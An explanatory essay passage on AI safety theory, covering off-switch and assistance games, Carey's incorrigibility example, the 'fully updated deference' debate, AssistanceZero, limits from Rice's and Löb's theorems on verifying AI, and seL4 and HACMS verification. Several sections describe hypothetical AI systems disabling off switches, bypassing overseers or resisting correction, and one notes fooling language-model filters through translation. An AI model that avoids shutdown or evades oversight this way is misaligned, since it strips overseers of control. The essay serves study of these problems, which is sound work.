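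What the robot should do when the human is unreliable depends on the stakes. If the bad outcome is worth −100 instead of −10, acting at once is worth −34 and waiting is worth 6 − 46e, where e is the human's error rate. Once the human errs more than about 13 per cent of the time, the robot should switch itself off. Under the same theory, the fallback should be permissive for mild risks and strict for severe ones.

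In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. A designer might try to secure obedience by making the robot permanently unsure of everything, but extra uncertainty makes it accomplish less even as it defers more. The loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### A prior that leaves out the truth

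All of this assumes that the robot's probabilities are sensible. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) shows that a programmer's mistake in the reward formula can make a system incorrigible, meaning that it doesn't let people correct it or shut it down.

In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, with each value equally likely. A safe action is always worth 1. One robot in ten has a plus sign typed in place of a minus in its formula, so it calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both numbers are bigger than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average value by 2.5, which is enough to keep it below zero regardless of what the human does.

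Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human, as the theory requires, but it is certain of the formula, so no order can reveal the mistake. Carey gets a better result by hard-coding the robot to stop on command. The human can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works only if the robot can't bypass the switch. Rewarding the robot for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. If the reward for shutting down exactly equals what the robot would have earned by carrying on, even a trivial gain from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot avoid it.

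Carey argues that people want an off switch mainly for cases where something else has gone wrong, so it should not depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. He recommends combining a small shutdown module, with code simple enough to verify, with a learning system that has no incentive to remove it. Proving that the module stops the machine on command is a much more modest goal than proving that the machine is beneficial, and it doesn't require knowing what people want.

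Russell and his colleagues listed errors in the model as a subject for future work and warned that an overconfident robot would be hard to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses part of the problem. A robot that learns goals in the ordinary way treats each human action as only a step towards finishing the task. The paper's robot assumes that the human may have chosen the action partly to inform it. It responds more strongly to human cues, even if its model of the human is inaccurate, which makes overconfidence less of a problem. The method gives exact solutions only when a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty, and a robot with Carey's sign error might still not stop, even with the stronger response.

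### "Fully updated deference"

Another objection comes from *updated deference*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The essay notes that a robot defers because the human knows something it doesn't. If human behaviour reveals what people want, the robot can learn it by watching and then has no reason to defer. Otherwise, it has no reason to defer in the first place. A robot that expects to learn everything later also has a reason to avoid being shut down now.

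Adding one option to the off-switch example shows this. Suppose the robot can disable the switch, watch the human for a while, and learn for certain whether the action is good. If watching reduces the value by k, this option is worth 6 − k. If the human errs one time in ten, asking is worth 5, so the robot gains by disabling the switch whenever k is less than 1. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human at the switch is the robot's only source of information. They acknowledge in their conclusion that other sources might give the robot an incentive to disable the switch, learn, and then decide.

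If the robot learns the truth, the human gains too, because 6 − k is more than 5. This behaviour becomes dangerous when combined with Carey's problem. A robot whose prior leaves out what people want will keep learning until it settles on the best of the wrong answers, and by then it will have disabled the switch.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) prints an exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky on this point. The post illustrates the objection with an AI that considers only the possibilities that people want the universe filled with blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. Russell replied that such an AI could exist only if someone gave it a prior that ruled out everything else, which a designer should never do. He also argued that disabling the switch to keep observing is itself an action, and that unless it is certain to be harmless,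 the AI should announce it and let the human object. He added that if the prior misses the true preferences only slightly, so that people get 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they are probably still far better off than on their own.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain, once it expects that further evidence won't be worth collecting, and that it can predict when it will reach that point. He expects any learning rule that people currently know how to write down to settle on values far from human ones, with disastrous results if a machine maximised them. He accepts that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full list of them. But he argues that a machine would respect an off switch only if its rule were perfect, in which case the switch would be unnecessary.

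Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, thinks the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. That seems right, and the theorems can't settle the disagreement because they assume a suitable prior. Russell's reply about the 99.9 per cent also depends on the error having small consequences, and Carey's example shows that a single wrong sign in a formula can have very large ones. In an assistance game, the robot doesn't have to prove that each action is beneficial, but its designer has to show that the prior allows for what people really want. In the exchange, Russell doesn't offer a way to check this before switching the machine on.

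### What the human cannot see

The original game also assumes that the human knows at least as much as the robot. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. Russell co-wrote the paper, so this criticism comes from his own research group.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth the following:

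| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it is proposing to run. On version 1.0 the average payoff from running the code is −1, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is +2, so the person agrees. Always asking therefore has an average payoff of 1. The assistant does best to run old code without asking and ask only about new code. The person can then infer from a question that the code is new, and the average payoff rises to 7/4. In this example, a perfectly rational person and a perfectly helpful assistant do best when the assistant sometimes bypasses the off switch.

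Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily restore deference. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. If the person knows the full number, the assistant stops asking about one type of code, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3.

Full disclosure works. If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person would refuse the two bad combinations and accept the two good ones, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they also prove that a channel with room for only some of the relevant messages can make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel. An AI agent that has run thousands of power-flow simulations may be unable to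 pass on everything that matters in the minute before a dispatcher has to decide.

### Solving a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

These theorems apply only if the machine solves the game, or comes close, which is hard even for a computer. The 2016 paper showed that the two-player problem reduces to a single-player one, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the complexity by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Even so, most experiments involved about ten possible goals or fewer.

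Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, went much further by building an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, a computer game in which players build with blocks. The human sees the blueprint of a house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the assistant doesn't. Both can move, place blocks and break them in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. Both gain a point for every correct change and lose one for every incorrect change.

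PPO, a standard learning algorithm, failed at this task. Nearly every block it placed early in training was wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. During training, a search program uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves before choosing one, as AlphaZero does in chess and Go. Training takes so many games that the researchers needed a simulated human. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning to make it build at a human pace.

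The simulated human needed 245 block actions to build about 90 per cent of a house alone. With the AssistanceZero assistant, it needed 179 and completed slightly more of the house. The assistant built about a quarter of the house. An assistant that learned by imitating a human expert, as chatbots do early in their training, reduced the number only to 241.

The researchers then tested the assistants with real people. After building a house once for practice, each participant built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several behaviours emerged that nobody had programmed. For example, when the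 assistant had built the walls too high and the human broke one block, it broke the other excess blocks itself.

This is good evidence that a machine can learn hidden goals on a much larger scale than before, and that treating the human as a partner works better than imitation in this setting. But it barely tests the disputed premises. The test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior suited them by design. The scoring formula was correct, and there was no off switch to avoid. The assistant couldn't ask questions in words, only respond to what the builder did. No one proved that the trained network finds the best strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding a PPO assistant only for its own blocks. This made it slightly more active, but they warn that such an assistant may learn to stop the human from building so that it can build instead.

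They suggest training language models in a similar way. The messages in a conversation would be the moves, and the hidden goal would be a task description or a set of software tests that the user can't see. The assistant would have reason to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, and little to gain from work that only looks finished.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (July 2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, again including Russell, study a human and an assistant who interact many times. The human sees the true state of the world, while the assistant sees only what the human does. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this repeated game. Over time the pair achieves at least about 63 per cent of the value of the best joint strategy, apart from a shortfall that shrinks with experience. Halving the average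 shortfall takes roughly sixteen times as many rounds. The paper also proves that, under the usual assumptions about which problems computers can solve quickly, no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage for every game, though many particular games may be easier.

### Beneficial to whom?

The Minecraft assistant served one builder with one blueprint. Most important decisions affect many people, and how a machine should weigh their interests is one of the open problems Russell lists for his approach.

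The best-known answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. He proved in 1955 that if every individual and the decision-maker follow the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and the decision-maker is indifferent between two options whenever all the individuals are, then the decision-maker must maximise a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, though the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

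Suppose a grid agent's switch is worth +10 to Ann, whose house keeps its power, and −6 to Ben, whose street goes dark. With equal weights the total is +4 and the switch is beneficial, but if Ben counts double, the total is −2. The agent can't find the right weights by watching Ann and Ben. Doubling all of Ben's utilities changes none of his choices, so his behaviour fits a loss of 6 and a loss of 12 equally well. Russell's third principle makes behaviour the source of information about preferences, but behaviour alone doesn't show how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's.

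The off-switch theorem also fails once there are two people, because it assumes that the human at the switch has the same payoff as the robot. If Ben holds the switch, he will turn the agent off, for a total of 0. An agent that maximises the equally weighted sum expects 4 from bypassing him, so it has reason to do so even though Ben is perfectly rational and knows what the switch would do. If Ann holds the switch, asking her permission does not protect anyone on Ben's street. A rule that the machine must ask first therefore has to specify whom it asks.

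Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all. Harsanyi wanted to exclude those based on sadism or envy, but somebody has to decide which these are. Russell also mentions goods that people value because others lack them, so that satisfying one person necessarily disappoints another. Cheng reports that in his Oxford talk Russell asked how much an AI should count the preferences of future generations, who can't switch it off, and whether it should respect preferences that others have manipulated for their own benefit.

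Preferences also change, and a machine can change them. Russell argues that software that selects social media posts to maximise clicks learns to alter its users so that their clicks become easier to predict. A machine that maximises how well people's preferences are satisfied could similarly make people want less, because they would then be easier to satisfy. The basic assistance game excludes this by treating the person's preferences, θ, as fixed. In practice, a designer would have to decide whether the machine should serve the preferences a person had before meeting it or the ones they have afterwards, and the person's behaviour at the end would be evidence only of the changed preferences.

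## Two theorems on what cannot be proved about programs

Russell's theorems show that a machine would be beneficial if it solved the right game. To rely on them, someone must still show that a particular program solves that game, or at least never does anything disastrous. Two results in mathematical logic from the 1950s limit what anyone can prove about programs. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no checking procedure can be right about every program. Löb's theorem (1955) implies that a machine that acts only on proofs has trouble approving a successor that reasons the way it does. Several writers have concluded from these results that no one can ever guarantee the safety of a very capable AI, but that conclusion is much less secure than the mathematics, which nobody disputes.

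### From halting to harm

Rice's theorem builds on a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs eventually finish, or halt, and others run forever. Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, which will happen.

Suppose a program, H, could correctly determine whether any program halts on any given input. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "halts" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". If we run D on its own text, H's output is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

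Now suppose someone offers a checker that can tell whether any program will ever do harm. Take any program M with any input, and write a new program that does two things:

1. It runs M on that input inside a simulation, where M can't affect anything outside.
2. If M finishes, it opens the valve on a tank of chlorine.

The first step is harmless, so the new program does harm if and only if M halts. We could then use the checker to find out whether M halts. Since M could be any program, this would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

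Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction. They call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. Rice proved that every question about what a program computes is undecidable, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. His theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines. It also doesn't cover questions about what a program does in its first thousand steps, which anyone can answer by running it that far.

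In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) applied the reduction to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They split containment into two procedures. One determines whether a program will harm people on a given input. The other runs the program if the first finds it harmless, and blocks it otherwise. The reduction, with an unspecified harmful operation in place of the chlorine valve, shows that the first procedure can't exist, and the second depends on it. The paper, published in a journal in 2021, concludes that containment is "in principle, impossible".

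### What a checker can still do

The theorem rules out a verifier that is both sound and complete for all programs. It allows a verifier that approves many safe programs, never approves a harmful one, and returns "unknown" for the rest. Engineers use verifiers of this kind on real software.

Even a short program can be hard to judge. Suppose a program checks whether each even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and opens the valve if it finds one that isn't. Nobody knows whether this program is safe, because nobody has proved Goldbach's conjecture, the claim from 1742 that no such number exists. But an engineer can run the search safely without a proof by replacing the instruction that opens the valve with one that prints the number.

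AI developers can do the same, because they choose which programs to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make this their main recommendation, because judging whether an arbitrary finished AI is safe may be impossible. If developers start with a few components they have proved safe, and combine them only in ways that preserve safety, they can build infinitely many different systems and know that every one is safe.

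Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this reply, arguing that formal verification works only for restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would need to be able to run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. A version of their theorem does apply to one fixed machine. If a machine runs whatever program it receives, and that program can open the valve directly, no checker can sort all the machine's possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones.

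However, a machine that can run every program need not let every program act on the world. A web browser will run almost any program that a web page contains, but a well-built browser doesn't let the page erase the user's files. Similarly, if the valve opens only when a human turns a key, and the machine can't turn the key or trick anyone into turning it, the valve stays shut whatever the machine computes. The hard part is establishing those two conditions for a very intelligent machine, which computability theory doesn't address.

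Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very demanding definition of containment. A strategy must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Blocking every run that lacks a proof of safety would prevent all the harm, but it would not count as containment because it would also block harmless runs that lack a proof. The theorem rules out preventing all harm without losing any usefulness.

Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people already run billions of programs without formal guarantees. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that launches a missile, yet people reasonably assume it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may well be right, but as they recognise, computability theory can't answer that question.

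### How long to wait for harm

If a program will cause harm on some input, a tester with no time limit can always discover it. The tester runs the program in a simulation for one step on the first possible input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. Every input eventually gets enough steps for any harm to appear. If the program is safe, the test never finishes, so the tester never learns that it is safe. The simulation also has to be accurate, because the tester can't see harm that the world model leaves out.

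If we could prove a program safe, we could stop waiting to see whether it causes harm. A computer can search for such a proof by checking all possible proofs in order of length, but some safe programs have no proof. If they all had one, we could run the test for harm and the search for a proof side by side, and one of the two would always finish. That would give us a checker that was right about every program, which the reduction rules out. Stronger axioms would let us prove more programs safe, but as long as the axioms never prove an unsafe program safe, some safe programs would still have no proof.

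What happens to a program therefore depends on the burden of proof:

| Program | Released only if proved safe | Released unless shown harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, with a proof | Released | Released |
| Safe, without a proof | Held back | Released |
| Harmful, but nobody has found the harm yet | Held back | Released |
| Harmful, and a test has found the harm | Held back | Held back |

Programs that stay undecided forever are all safe, since any harm would eventually have appeared. A rule that requires proof of safety never releases these programs, so we lose whatever use they would have had. A rule that requires someone to show harm releases them, but it also releases harmful programs that nobody has tested for long enough.

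No formula can give, for every program, a number of steps after which harm is no longer possible. If one could, testers could run any program for that many steps and learn whether it ever causes harm, which is again impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers, very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before halting. They run on a Turing machine, a minimal mathematical model of a computer. The champion among programs with five internal states halts after 47,176,870 steps. One with six states, found in 2010, halts after more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps, although its instructions fit in a table with twelve entries. If that program opened a valve when it finished, no test could run long enough to observe the harm.

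Busy beavers also show how much people can prove without a general method for solving the halting problem. In 2016, researchers believed that about 40 unresolved five-state programs ran forever but couldn't prove it. In 2024, an online collaboration settled all of them and confirmed the champion with a computer-checked proof. People now know whether each of the roughly 17 trillion five-state programs halts.

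### An agent that acts only on proof

A developer might have the AI itself do the proving, especially if the AI will build its own successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied an agent that takes an action only if it finds a proof that the action achieves its goal. They wanted an agent that could build similar agents with the same goal, which would then build more, like tiles repeating across a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of Löb's theorem, a problem that LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls the Löbian obstacle.

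Löb's theorem concerns proof systems, which consist of axioms and rules of inference. Let T be a proof system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □P for "there is a proof of P in T". Anyone who relies on T believes that □P implies P for every statement P. Löb proved that T can prove "□P implies P" only when it can prove P.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if □S, then P". Logicians have a standard method for constructing such self-referential sentences. Suppose T proves "□P implies P".

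1. If there is a proof of S in T, then T can also verify that the proof exists, which gives □S. S and □S together give P. So if T proves S, it proves P.
2. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within T, so T proves "□S implies □P".
3. Combining this with "□P implies P" gives a proof in T of "□S implies P".
4. But that is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
5. By step 1, T proves P.

Now suppose that the agent runs the town's power grid, and that its goal is to keep the lights on tomorrow. It could hand control to a faster successor that uses the same proof system T and follows the same rule. To approve the handover, the agent needs a proof in T that the lights will stay on, and the obvious argument goes like this:

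1. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in T that the action keeps the lights on. The agent can establish this by examining the successor's code.
2. So for whatever action the successor takes, there is a proof in T that the action keeps the lights on.
3. So the action keeps the lights on.

Löb's theorem blocks the move from 2 to 3. T can justify that move only for an action that T can already prove will keep the lights on. The agent would have to work through the successor's possible actions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a faster successor. If we added a general axiom to T saying that whatever the resulting system proves is true, then by Löb's theorem that system would prove every statement, including that cutting every line keeps the lights on.

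By default, the agent does nothing without a proof, so it keeps control even if the successor would do the job perfectly. People who accept T can see that the successor will act only on sound proofs, but they rely on a principle that the agent can't prove in T. Its designers could write that principle into the rule by letting the agent hand over to any successor that provably uses the same rule and axioms, which the agent can check from the code. But the handover would then rest on the designers' confidence in T rather than on a proof that the lights will stay on, and no later generation could adopt better axioms.

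### Weaker successors and probabilities

One partial escape is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Suppose the first agent reasons in T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, because the two systems are different, so this agent can approve a successor that uses T. By adding such axioms in layers, designers can build an agent that starts a chain of a hundred handovers. But each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before it, even though the handovers are meant to be improvements, and the last agent can't approve any successor by this method.

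Another option is to accept less than certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong didn't show that agents who reason probabilistically would trust their successors. Demski and colleagues offer some first results, which they describe as mathematical sketches. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face.

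In the simplest case, the agent decides in a single calculation what it will do in every possible situation. Demski and colleagues assume that its payoff depends only on how it behaves, not on how its program works. The agent then gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could behave in the new way without the rewrite. They consider this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later version of itself whose decisions it can't predict, and a powerful agent couldn't realistically plan everything at once.

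An agent that decides one situation at a time does face this problem, because it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one of their examples, the agent chooses a red or a green button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before the second. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent assigns a probability above two-thirds to its other choice being red, red has the higher expected payoff. It may therefore press red both times and earn only $5, which would give it a reason to rewrite itself into an agent that plans both choices together. Demski and colleagues can prove that this type of agent has no incentive to modify itself if they assume that no such situations exist, but they call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and look for weaker ones.

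Even a perfect theorem of this kind would show only that an agent does not want to change its goal. An agent with a harmful goal would keep it just as reliably.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, comes closer to the step that Löb's theorem blocks. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and the method adjusts them so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. In the long run, the method comes to trust its own later judgements. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it already gives that statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more. A proof-seeking agent thus has difficulty approving an equal largely because it requires certainty.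 But the method's trust in itself is guaranteed only in the limit, with no usable bound on how long it takes, and the algorithm is far too slow for real problems.

### A question that a safe system can't answer

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) claim in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at the same time. They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". A system is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

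Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is a system, A, that judges whether programs always halt. Someone writes a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A's output is "halts", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, its output can't be "halts", because that would make the output false. So the program stops, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove that it does. A can never give this correct answer, so it isn't an AGI. They obtain similar results for planning, for determining whether a route exists through a network, and for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of firm answers.

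The human's one advantage over A is the assumption that A is safe. Without it, the human has shown only that "if A is safe, this program halts", and A could safely output that conditional statement too. Another AI system that assumed A was safe could solve the puzzle as easily as the human. Humans can be caught in the same way, for example by a program that loops forever if Ann writes down that it halts. Panigrahy and Sharan don't make the general claim that machines can't match human reasoning.

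Their result depends on a definition of AGI that excludes a system for failing to answer one puzzle, even if it can do everything else. They accept that looser definitions might allow all three properties together and still be useful. For a rule that requires proof, the practical loss is that A must answer "don't know" about one program that someone designed to defeat it. Their definition of safety also differs considerably from the ordinary one, since a system that makes only true claims could still give someone correct instructions for building a bomb.

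### Machines that always halt

Despite their title, Melo and colleagues rely on more than halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed amount of computation, so it always halts. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs. A tester could in principle run the network on each of them and use a "judge" program to decide whether every output is acceptable. A computer could therefore determine whether the network is aligned, though Melo and colleagues stress that the answer may be no.

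Without the limit on the input, the argument fails. Given any program M, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs M for n steps, and produces a harmful output if M has finished by then. The new program halts for every n. But whether it produces a harmful output for any n depends on whether M ever halts, so no general method can decide whether such programs are harmful.

Even with both limits, checking every input is usually hopeless. A 100-word request drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms. Melo and colleagues suggest designing systems with about 2⁸⁰ states, or roughly 10²⁴, still a huge number to go through one at a time.

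Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is a filter. The judge examines each output as the system produces it and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This works for any model that always halts, and nobody has to establish anything about the model beforehand. For example, a network that rates its confidence that a picture shows a cat might produce a number above 1. A final step that cuts the number off at 1 guarantees a valid probability. They admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty for a chatbot. They also note that people fool language models by translating a forbidden request into an acceptable one and then translating the answer back, and a judge that sees only the acceptable version of the answer would let it through.

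The halting problem arises again with agents, because an agent may run a language model repeatedly, feeding each output into the next run, and the whole process may never finish even though every run does. A judge that waits for the final result may then never receive one. Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also propose an objective with a penalty that grows the longer the agent runs. This gives the agent a reason to stop but, unlike the counter, works only if the agent pursues its objective correctly.

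### Is verifiably safe AGI impossible?

The most sweeping claim comes from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026), which argues that a truly general system can't be lastingly certified as safe, however good engineering becomes.

He relies on Rice's theorem for a system that doesn't change and has unlimited possible inputs. For finite systems, he uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. He uses it to reply to Melo and colleagues, arguing that a check on one finite computer doesn't cover all the other configurations a self-modifying AI might turn itself into.

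But like Rice's theorem, Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for every statement. Many particular statements about all finite structures are easy to prove, such as that every finite list of different numbers has a largest member. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that an exhaustive search can in principle certify any one fixed finite system.

His second argument concerns systems that modify themselves. He considers a modification rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He proves that, under some technical conditions, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will change its safety status. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety.

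That conclusion doesn't follow, as a small example shows. Suppose each version of a program prints one number, and a version fails the specification if it prints 0 or prints nothing. Each modification adds 1 to the number, except that a program that prints 7 becomes one that prints 0. This rule meets the theorem's conditions. Yet a program that starts by printing 8 will then print 9, 10, 11 and so on. Its behaviour keeps changing, but it is easy to prove that it will never print 0.

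The theorem establishes that no method can certify every system under such a rule. A developer can instead restrict a system to modifications that provably preserve the specification. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that his theorem may not apply to such a system, but points out that the system would lose some of its ability to improve itself.

His third argument is about testing. Suppose a verifier runs a system on a finite set of inputs and passes it if it behaves correctly on all of them. Someone who knows the set can construct a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. Even if the verifier tests more inputs each time the system changes, the system can still pass every test while remaining unsafe. This is a serious warning to anyone who relies on test results alone, but a verifier that also reads the program can cover every input at once. For example, if the only output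 instruction in a program prints the word "no", the verifier can tell without any testing that the program will never print anything else.

Gumbau Mezquita doesn't think a second AI could solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need its own supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple program can check proofs about a far more complicated one. His list of practical remedies includes this arrangement under the heading "Inversion of Burden". The AI has to attach a proof of safety to each action, which a simple, fast checker verifies, and it has to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. He presents this loss as evidence of a structural conflict, though a rule that requires proof is meant to exclude actions whose safety is undecided.

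*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues from undecidability that perfect alignment is mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems. Undecidability alone doesn't establish this, because it means only that no method can identify all the aligned programs, and a program can be aligned even if no one can identify it. The paper recommends letting agents with different values keep one another in check. In its experiment, language models held ten debates on ethical questions while a human or contrarian models tried to change their minds. Openly available models shifted their opinions more often than proprietary ones. The debates provide evidence about how easily the models are swayed, but they didn't test whether a mixture of agents prevents harm.

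For a fixed, finite system, the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. Gumbau Mezquita gives the example of chess, which has around 10⁴⁴ possible positions. A computer could in principle work out the correct result for every position, but no real computer could get through them all. He also argues that verifying a fixed system can be about this hard in the worst case. But developers can design a system for verification, which may make it far easier to check than an arbitrary system of the same size.

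## What has been proved about real software and small neural networks

Rice's theorem doesn't prevent engineers from designing a particular program together with a proof that it is correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system that controls how all other programs use memory and the processor, so a mistake in it can undo every protection built on top. Researchers at the Australian laboratory NICTA finished proving seL4's code correct in 2009.

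### seL4 and its assumptions

The main theorem is that seL4's C code does what its specification describes and nothing else. It covers every possible input and every order in which programs might call the kernel, far more than testers could try. According to the seL4 project, some versions of the kernel also have proofs that the machine code running on the processor matches the C code, or that a program can't change another program's data, interfere with its access to resources or read its information without permission. The protections between programs hold only if the system is set up properly, since the kernel can't protect two programs from each other if their owner has let each write to the other's memory.

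*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) puts the kernel at about 10,000 lines of C and its proof at about 480,000. The team needed two person-years to design and write the kernel, eleven to prove it correct, and another nine to improve their proof tools. CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into machine code, took only three person-years. Fisher and colleagues think the specifications explain part of the difference. A compiler is correct if the translated program behaves like the original, but nobody can describe a correct microkernel so briefly.

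seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems hold:

- The hardware works as the mathematical model predicts.
- About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm processors) are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of start-up code have put the kernel into a proper initial state.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the kernel.

The confidentiality theorem also leaves out timing, so a program might still work out a secret by measuring how long an operation takes.

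The project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of code or assumption that the proof left out, including the start-up code. This is the project's own account, but outsiders found a similar pattern in CompCert. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, reported 325 bugs in C compilers in 2011 after testing them with randomly generated programs. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part of the compiler and in its model of the hardware.

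The specification itself may still differ from what people want, as Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof*, a page by the group behind seL4, warns.

### Hackers against a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether verified software would withstand real attackers. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) began by giving a "red team" of professional hackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The team connected to a small drone in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

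Researchers then rebuilt the drone's software, writing much of it in new languages that prevent common memory errors. They proved that the drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and would eventually act on every valid message that reached it. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the design, but couldn't break in.

The next round added Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. This time the researchers deliberately kept some unverified software. On the drone, they put Linux and a camera application in one compartment and the security-critical code in another, and used seL4 to keep the two apart. Boeing's engineers set up the helicopter in a similar way. The red team received full administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if they had already broken in. After six weeks they had not escaped from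 it or disrupted either aircraft's operation. In one test they attacked the drone from inside while it was flying, which destroyed the camera application but left all flight-critical functions working. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs, because the researchers also added authentication and separated the components, which would have helped even without verification. The six weeks of failed attacks are evidence from testing, so they cover only the attacks the red team tried. The red team had no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware was correct. But the proofs gave the researchers a reason to expect other attackers to fail under the same conditions.

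HACMS also reduced the amount of software that needed a proof. The camera application didn't have to be proved safe, because the kernel contained whatever it did. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the parts on which security depends, much as Carey recommends for an AI system's shutdown module. The kernel can stop a camera application from overwriting the flight software, but it can't detect whether the application has mistaken a person for a tree.

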